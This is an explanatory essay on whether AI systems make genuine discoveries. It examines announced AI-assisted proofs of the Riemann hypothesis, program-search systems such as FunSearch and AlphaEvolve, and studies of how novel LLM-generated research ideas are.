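The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states only that β never exceeds some fixed number below 1. If that number were 0.9, the error at x = 10²⁰ could be around 10¹⁸, whereas the full hypothesis limits it to around 10¹⁰. Nobody had proved even this weaker statement until OpenAI announced a proof on 6 October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. It combines many familiar ideas in a new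 way. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that people had "toyed with" much of the material but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put it together.

#### Why mathematicians accept the proof

On 20 November, Alpöge claimed in a four-page note on his website that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and a generalised version, which covers a larger family of functions. He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a written proof.

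Lean relies on a small program called a kernel, which accepts a step in a proof only if it follows from the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A kernel can't check whether the theorem at the top of the file is really the Riemann Hypothesis, so people have to do that.

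Mint (2026) reports that the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof within a day. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems that the proof uses.

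On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems that also passed Rubinstein's checks. At about 76,000 lines, it is less than half a per cent of the original length, so most of the original code was unnecessary.

#### What Alpöge supplied and what he credits to Claude

The argument grew out of a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov worked in a simpler setting, where polynomials play the part of whole numbers and an analogue of the Riemann Hypothesis was already a theorem. To count the solutions of an equation, he built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero several times over. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If there are N solutions and each counts m times, then

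N × m ≤ D, so N ≤ D / m

With a degree of 1,000 and each zero repeated 10 times, there can be at most 100 solutions. More repeats give a tighter limit.

A derivative detects a repeated zero. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are both zero at 3. But nobody can differentiate a whole number in this way, so Stepanov's method did not carry over to ordinary primes. As a substitute, Alpöge's note describes a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in the chain takes the place of one repeat of the zero.

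In passages that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he chose the direction. He says he set out to combine two ideas from a simple "toy" problem and found the right setting for them. He credits Claude with suggesting the length of the chain, √X links for a sum over primes up to X, or 1,000 links for a sum up to one million. He writes that Claude made tens of comparable contributions and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

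It is less clear who thought of using theta lifts. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge says he found the substitute, but his note says the toy problem "led us" to it. His timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov's method, so one of the ideas he started from may also have come from an AI.

This division of credit is based on Alpöge's own account. He works for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, and he admits that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He warned that his description of them "might make zero sense", and number theorists agree that it is hard to follow. Quanta Magazine notes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. It is therefore stronger evidence of what a specialist and a model can do together than of what Claude could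 do alone.

#### What is known about the argument

Alpöge said he had left out a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages, but *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later said this was a joke. Other people have tried to write the argument in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein's 265-page draft, which he wrote with the help of several AI models, reduces the main estimate to 13 statements that it doesn't prove. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes longer versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the writing, and at the start of December no independent expert had reviewed a complete version.

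The outline is becoming clearer, though. According to Root.cz, one central idea is to build objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. A simple comparison is a positive whole number that can be divided by 2 ten times. It must be at least 1,024, so proving that it is smaller would give a contradiction.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, describes how the proof's three steps fit together. First, a chain of theta lifts gives an upper limit on certain sums over primes, for long ranges of x. Second, a zero with real part above ½ would eventually push those sums over the limit, so none exists. Third, the nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part ½, so none lie to the left of it either, and all of them have real part exactly ½. The last two steps use well-understood analysis, and nearly all the difficulty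 is in the first.

#### How new it is

The proof is at least a new combination, joining Stepanov's method to theta lifts and several other parts of modern number theory that nobody had used together for this purpose. It is harder to say whether the proof also contains a new concept. The best candidate is the very long chain that imitates repeated zeros, but theta lifts already existed, as did the idea that whole numbers need a replacement for the derivative.

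Keating's first impression was that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, thinks it's too early to say how much of it is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the code, said mathematicians know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is".

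Before the proof, many experts expected the problem to require new theory. Terence Tao said in March that he and his colleagues were "pretty sure" it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A new connection would be a new combination of existing ideas, so Tao's forecast didn't require a new concept. Existing tools may also reach further than anyone thought. Alessandro Maria Masullo's unfinished manuscript of more than 900 pages, which he wrote without AI, would support that if it is correct and uses mostly familiar methods.

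### How often models succeed

A list of famous successes doesn't show how often models fail. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems before announcing the unit distance result, but the announcement doesn't give the number of problems. In October, the company released about 700 results at once, but that total alone doesn't give a success rate.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models on difficult mathematics, ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on 68 open Erdős problems with a fixed budget. Astra solved two, or about 3%. With only two successes, the true rate for problems like these could easily be anywhere between 1% and 10%.

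A success rate of 3% doesn't show how the model found its two solutions. The retrieval account predicts that correct solutions to unsolved problems will be rare, but almost everyone who attempts an open problem fails, including people who are certainly reasoning. The 68 Erdős problems may also have been harder than average, because other researchers and models may have solved the easier ones first, and a larger budget might have raised the score. The low rate does mean that one should not expect a model to solve a particular open problem just because models have solved famous ones.

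Even a low success rate can produce many discoveries if the answers are easy to check. At 3%, a company that tried 1,000 problems would solve about 30. Without a reliable way to check the answers, it could not tell those 30 correct proofs from hundreds of convincing but wrong ones.

### Has a model had a new idea?

In February, when First Proof appeared, Hairer said he had yet to see a plausible example of an LLM coming up with a genuinely new idea or concept. Using class field towers to place points on a plane was surely a new idea, and the experts who explained that proof treated it as one, although the towers themselves were an old concept. Hairer's doubt about new concepts has held up better than his doubt about new ideas, because no mathematician quoted here has identified a concept that a model clearly invented.

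This may partly be because mathematicians haven't had time to look. They needed weeks to explain the quasi-Riemann proof, and some expect to need months or years for the Riemann proof. It may also be because of how people use and train the models. A computer can check a solution to a problem such as the Riemann Hypothesis because the problem is stated precisely, but no program can check whether a concept is worth having.

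In *Terence Tao*, his March interview with Tao, Patel gives an example of how slow that kind of checking can be. Copernicus put the planets on circular orbits around the Sun, and his predictions were at first less accurate than those of the old Earth-centred system. His idea was better, but only Kepler's later work showed why. A system rewarded only for accurate predictions would have rejected it. Reinforcement learning on checked answers could discourage new concepts in the same way, although nobody has shown that it does.

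People also disagree about what the new proofs are worth without an explanation. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as comparing the Riemann result to strip-mining, which collects all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren. He thought mathematicians had so far learned almost nothing from it. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University similarly complained that mathematics is about asking why, and that the proof doesn't answer this. These are fair criticisms of the proof as a contribution to human understanding, but they aren't evidence that it fails to solve the problem or that Claude retrieved it.

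Mathematicians usually judge a new concept by whether it helps with other problems. An early test is under way. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to some of the Dedekind zeta functions, which play the same role for larger number systems as Riemann's function does for whole numbers. Root.cz reports that the code passed an independent check but relies on three published theorems without proving them, and someone still has to confirm that it states them correctly.

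## Program search, laboratory science and research ideas

Before language models began proving open conjectures, critics could point out that the models had discovered almost nothing. In 2025, Cole Wyeth, who studies the theory of AI, wrote on LessWrong that LLMs had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". He accepted that they could use standard methods to solve problems they hadn't seen before, but he didn't think they could do original research.

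Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, asked the forum's readers for counterexamples. He had heard a rumour about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. An LLM suggested a cause and a change to the set-up, and the change fixed the problem. The chemist assumed the advice came from the internet, but couldn't find it there even knowing what to look for. Demski wanted a confirmed case of an insight that had helped a real project and wasn't available anywhere else.

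Wyeth said that proving an open conjecture would count, provided nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. Models have since proved such conjectures. But he described his standard as "conceptual knowledge production", which is closer to requiring a new concept.

Early evidence that language models could produce new research ideas was weak. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that OpenAI's o1-pro gave him an original idea for cancer treatment, but someone replied that he was overly enthusiastic about AI and asked whether the idea had worked. In a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, LLMs suggested a conjecture and found a clearer proof of it than the researchers' own, but the researchers seem to have proved it first, and they had to pick the good proof out of many bad ones.

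One commenter thought that having a person pick out the good ideas shouldn't disqualify the model. A mathematician working alone also thinks up several half-baked ideas and rejects most of them, so when a model suggests ideas and a person filters them, the insight comes from both.

An idea helps answer Demski's question only if it is correct, was not available to the model in its training text, on the web or in the prompt, and came from the model rather than from the people or programs around it. When a model searches for computer programs, another program can check that a result beats the published record, so most of the argument is about whether the model deserves the credit. In laboratory science, even showing that an idea is correct and new is often hard.

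### How FunSearch found a larger cap set

One commenter nominated FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) described it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch's best-known result is about cap sets.

In the cap set problem, each point has n coordinates, and each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. For example, (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) form a line. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one.

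The points that use only 0s and 1s always form a cap set, because three such points can't have three different values in any coordinate. This gives 2ⁿ points in n dimensions, or 256 in eight. Mathematicians had found a cap set of 496 points in eight dimensions, but they know the maximum only up to six. There are around 3^1,600 possibilities in eight dimensions, far too many to try them all.

FunSearch looks for a short program that generates a cap set, not for the set itself. People write most of the program. It ranks all 6,561 points by a "priority" function, then goes down the ranking and adds each point unless it would complete a line. The result is therefore always a valid cap set, and its size depends only on the priority function. If the function treats every point alike and the program takes them in numerical order, the result is the set of 256. FunSearch improves the function in a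 loop:

1. It picks two earlier priority functions from a database, favouring high-scoring and short ones.
2. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, naming them priority_v0 and priority_v1, and adds the heading of an empty function, priority_v2.
3. An LLM writes the missing function.
4. An ordinary program runs the new function and measures the cap set it produces.
5. FunSearch discards functions that fail to run properly and adds the rest to the database.

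FunSearch repeats this about a million times. It keeps several separate populations of functions, so that one early success doesn't crowd out other approaches. Every four hours it clears the worse half of the populations and restarts each one with a good function from a population in the better half.

The LLM's part is just to complete text. When the prompt shows two versions of a function, the second better than the first, a likely continuation is a third version that resembles them and may be better still.

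In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, so the model can't have copied it. Only four of 140 runs succeeded. The winning function ranked points partly by whether the same value appeared in mirrored positions, such as second and second from last. The researchers used this pattern to work out a simpler description of the set by hand.

### The guesser and the checker

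This division of labour is close to the one Kambhampati recommends in LLM-Modulo, where an LLM proposes and a separate program decides. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) named FunSearch as work in the same spirit. They described FunSearch's LLM as specially fine-tuned on the task, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues say they used a general code-writing model that had not been trained on their problems.

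In LLM-Modulo, several "critics" check each proposal, some for correctness and others for style. Their feedback can be a bare "no, try again", a list of every mistake, or a suggested repair. If the correctness critics are reliable, every answer that passes them is reliable too.

But a checker can't help if the model never proposes an acceptable solution. Kambhampati and colleagues report that LLM performance on Blocksworld rose to 82% with up to 15 rounds of feedback. On Mystery Blocksworld, the version with misleading names, it reached only about 10%, because the model had trouble producing plausible plans at all.

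FunSearch is therefore consistent with Kambhampati's view, which allows for the occasional good guess. But it refutes the popular argument that a retriever or a completer can never contribute to a discovery. Even if the LLM in FunSearch only retrieves and completes, the loop as a whole found something nobody knew.

### How much of the discovery belongs to the model

In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) thought the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted. Nobody tells the LLM that it is working on cap sets, or how the rest of the program will use its function. Davis argued that even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability would have no chance to use that ability in the LLM's place. He concluded that we can learn nothing from the result about an LLM's knowledge of mathematics.

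Romera-Paredes and colleagues partly agree. They say the LLM uses little context about the problem and call it a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

To test how much the LLM contributes, they also replaced it with hand-written rules for changing the code at random. The problem was to build a different set of points, which mathematicians use to construct large cap sets in higher dimensions. According to Davis, the best FunSearch run began 1,161 points short of the maximum. It was 468 short after 840 calls to the LLM and 75 short after about 88,500, and it reached the maximum after 1.7 million. The version without an LLM needed more than a million attempts to get within 800 points of the maximum.

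Davis is right that this isn't mathematical understanding. But the LLM's suggestions were far better than random changes, and the difference must come from what it learned in training about how people write programs. It applied that to functions for a problem it had no information about, which is more than returning stored text.

People also contributed during the search. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed that one of the programs treated four groups of three coordinates symmetrically, a symmetry nobody had known the problem allowed. The team then searched only for solutions with this symmetry. The size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ for some constant C. FunSearch alone had raised the proven lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the narrower search raised it to 2.2202. Davis gives Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for this exchange, which seems too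 high, since Ellenberg found the symmetry in code that the LLM had written.

#### AlphaEvolve

Davis's main objection doesn't apply to FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025. Its prompts describe the problem and can include advice from experts. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* and reproduced a comparison with FunSearch that includes these differences:

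| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| **What changes** | One function of up to 10 to 20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| **What the LLM sees** | Only earlier solutions | The problem, feedback and other context |
| **LLM samples needed** | Millions | Thousands |
| **Effect of a better LLM** | None | Better results |

AlphaEvolve usually writes programs that search for a solution instead of programs that state one. Each program might get 100 seconds to improve on the best solution so far, and it is scored on the best one it finds. One slow LLM call can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Successful programs tend to search broadly early in a run, and later ones make fine adjustments.

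On most of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution, and on several it found a better one. The researchers also asked it for single programs that work for every size of a problem, and it found such a general construction for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. A second AI system then proved that the construction worked, and a third translated the proof into Lean.

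The last row of the table bears on how much credit the LLM deserves. If the LLM were only a source of random variation, a more capable one would make little difference. Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one on an easy problem, and that the cheap model never produced the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem. Occasional suggestions from a weaker model sometimes helped, though, apparently because they differed from the stronger model's.

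#### What people supply

Evolution may matter less in systems like AlphaEvolve than the name suggests. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. One asks an LLM for many separate programs and keeps the best. The other shows the LLM a random selection of earlier programs that ran, without favouring the better ones. Each of the three methods had a budget of $20 per problem for nine mathematical problems. The first simple method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them, and the second did so on six.

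The models weren't recalling AlphaEvolve's results, because their training data ended before those results came out. The simple methods' results also shift some credit from the evolutionary loop to the LLM. The choice of loop can still matter, since *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) reports a search method that did at least as well as both simple methods on every problem tested.

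The way people had set up the problem mattered more than the LLM or the loop. AlphaEvolve had improved the record for one inequality by lowering it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large. An expert's hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve with a problem about packing circles into a square. It found the best known result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them.

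Reports differ on how much work the set-up takes. Georgiev and colleagues usually prepared a problem in a few hours or less. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A program can score highly under a flawed rule without solving the real problem, so people often have to fix the rule and start again.

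In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the changes that LLMs made to programs in 121 runs. The most common change was adjusting a number. Structural changes and new software libraries were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run.

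The researchers then took 15 programs from partway through runs on mathematical problems and had an ordinary optimisation program adjust the numbers in them, with only 24 tests per program. In 13 cases, this did at least as well as the full run. On problems like these, the LLM's useful contribution seems to be the program's structure, which it often finds fairly early, and much of the rest of the run is tuning that doesn't need a language model.

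When Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the exact prompt that had led to a breakthrough, it almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically scored about three-quarters as well. A model reciting one stored solution would be more likely to repeat itself.

### Paying for more attempts

The LLM in FunSearch doesn't change during the search, so it learns about the problem only from the functions in its prompt. TTT-Discover, from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026), instead keeps training the model as it works, using reinforcement learning on a single unsolved problem.

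Ordinary RL tries to raise the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent answer. Suppose one version of a model scores 10 on every attempt, and another scores 0 nine times and 20 once. The first has the higher average, 10 versus 2, but the second has found the better solution. TTT-Discover therefore gives extra weight to the best attempts. With an open model and a few hundred dollars per problem, it set records on two mathematical problems and wrote graphics-chip code that ran up to twice as fast as the previous best.

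In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) puts systems like this in a different category from ordinary chatbots. A knowledge-sharing model learns from human judgement, so it passes on what people already know. A knowledge-creating model can go beyond that because it learns from a source of truth other than people's opinions, such as a program that measures speed. Cunningham describes a continuum between the two.

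He predicts that the two kinds will gain different amounts from extra computation on one problem. A user can learn what an expert would think from a single query, and further queries add little. But if each attempt has some chance of producing a better algorithm, using billions of tokens on one problem can be worthwhile.

FunSearch illustrates the prediction. About 3% of its runs found the 512-point cap set, so the chance of at least one success is about 50% with 24 runs and 94% with 100. By contrast, asking a model for a stranger's birthday 100 times gives no way to choose between its guesses.

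However, FunSearch doesn't fit Cunningham's explanation, because its LLM had no RL on the problem and had learned mostly from code that people wrote. The ground truth came from a program outside the model that measured the cap sets. Whether extra computing helps depends on the kind of model and on having a reliable check, either during training or afterwards.

Cunningham also suggests that most everyday problems reduce to a few standard types with known best methods. A model that recognises the type and applies the textbook method has solved a new instance. In his view, creating knowledge means improving one of those methods, which is much harder and much more valuable.

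If knowledge-creating models were already common, discoveries should be speeding up. *Q* (2026), an August note from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, looked for such a speed-up in public records. Reports of security flaws had increased sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed nine flaws in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up too, though that was harder to measure. But METR found no clear acceleration across seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient.

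AI had contributed to two of the seven. One AI system cut the record time for training a small image classifier by about 23%, but improvements of that size were already normal. METR finds the lack of acceleration puzzling, given how easily TTT-Discover set its records. People may have spent more on looking for security flaws, or optimisation may be harder for LLMs. Companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret, as Cunningham expected, in which case public records would understate progress.

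### When the check takes years

Testing a single biological hypothesis may take years, so researchers often judge an AI system on questions whose answers they have found but not yet published. This method works only if those answers haven't leaked.

The best-known case is Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, in which several agents running on Gemini propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can make them more dangerous. They wanted to know how the same piece could turn up in very different species. These pieces travel in shells that need a tail to enter a cell, and the team had found that the pieces take tails from many viruses that infect bacteria. Each kind of tail lets them enter different species. Penadés put the question to the co-scientist before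 the team had published this finding, and after two days it ranked the same explanation first.

The system had the team's 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA take viruses' tails in order to spread, so it could have retrieved part of the answer, which had seemed impossible. It still had to work out that they use tails from many viruses to reach new species. Penadés told New Scientist that all the pieces had already been published separately and that the system had put them together. By that account, the answer was a new combination, though a smaller one than the first reports suggested.

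Another objection, raised in the discussion under Demski's question, is that the co-scientist gave five hypotheses, and one of five guesses may well sound like the answer to someone who already knows it. This would explain a vague match better than a specific one. Penadés said that the other four hypotheses also made sense and that his team began investigating one it had never considered. If experiments confirm that hypothesis, it will be better evidence than the famous one, because nobody knew the answer when the system proposed it.

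Another commenter suspected that researchers who report such successes choose questions they know have a satisfying answer and give the system many clues. Choosing the question is a large part of research, so a test like this leaves out some of the hardest work.

A dispute in September 2026 was about whether Claude had prior access to other researchers' findings. Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

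If so, checking Claude's training data wouldn't settle the matter, because the findings could have reached the model through a prompt. Buckmaster raised a similar concern about his drafts on the Navier–Stokes problem. The Copenhagen group's account is compatible with Claude having added something of its own. Finding out would require a record of what the researchers told Claude and what it suggested afterwards.

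### Ideas that look new

Anecdotes like these depend on which cases people choose to report. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford ran a controlled comparison instead. They asked 49 researchers in language processing to write research proposals and had an LLM write others on the same topics. They used an LLM to give all the proposals a similar style, so that reviewers couldn't easily tell who had written them. The 79 expert reviewers rated novelty from 1 to 10, giving the LLM's ideas an average of 5.6 and the researchers' ideas 4.8.

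The LLM also repeated itself. When the team had it generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. Repeatedly asking for more would soon produce the same ideas in different words.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned LLM and human ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell much more for the LLM's ideas than for the human ones, on novelty as well as effectiveness, and the LLM's earlier advantage disappeared. Its ideas were evidently better at sounding original than at leading to good research, as one would expect from a system trained to produce plausible text.

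An idea can also look new because the reader doesn't know the original. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to search specifically for earlier work that matched the content of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing research or borrowed heavily from it, usually without acknowledging the source. These documents reworded their sources, so ordinary plagiarism software didn't reliably catch them.

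This matches the retrieval account, in which a model restates a stored idea in new wording. It also casts doubt on the novelty ratings in the first Stanford study, because a reviewer who has never read the original will rate a good paraphrase as highly novel. But the experts didn't find a source for the other three-quarters of the documents. Some of those may have had sources the experts missed, and others may have been new but not good.

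Asking a model only for ideas also leaves out most of what researchers do. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both pieces of research. The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

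Two projects are too few to establish a failure rate, and the judges already had their own answers to the same questions. Still, the result is consistent with how program search differs from open-ended research. FunSearch could discard almost a million bad suggestions because a program measured every cap set. The agents had to judge for themselves whether an experiment answered the question that mattered, because no program can measure that.
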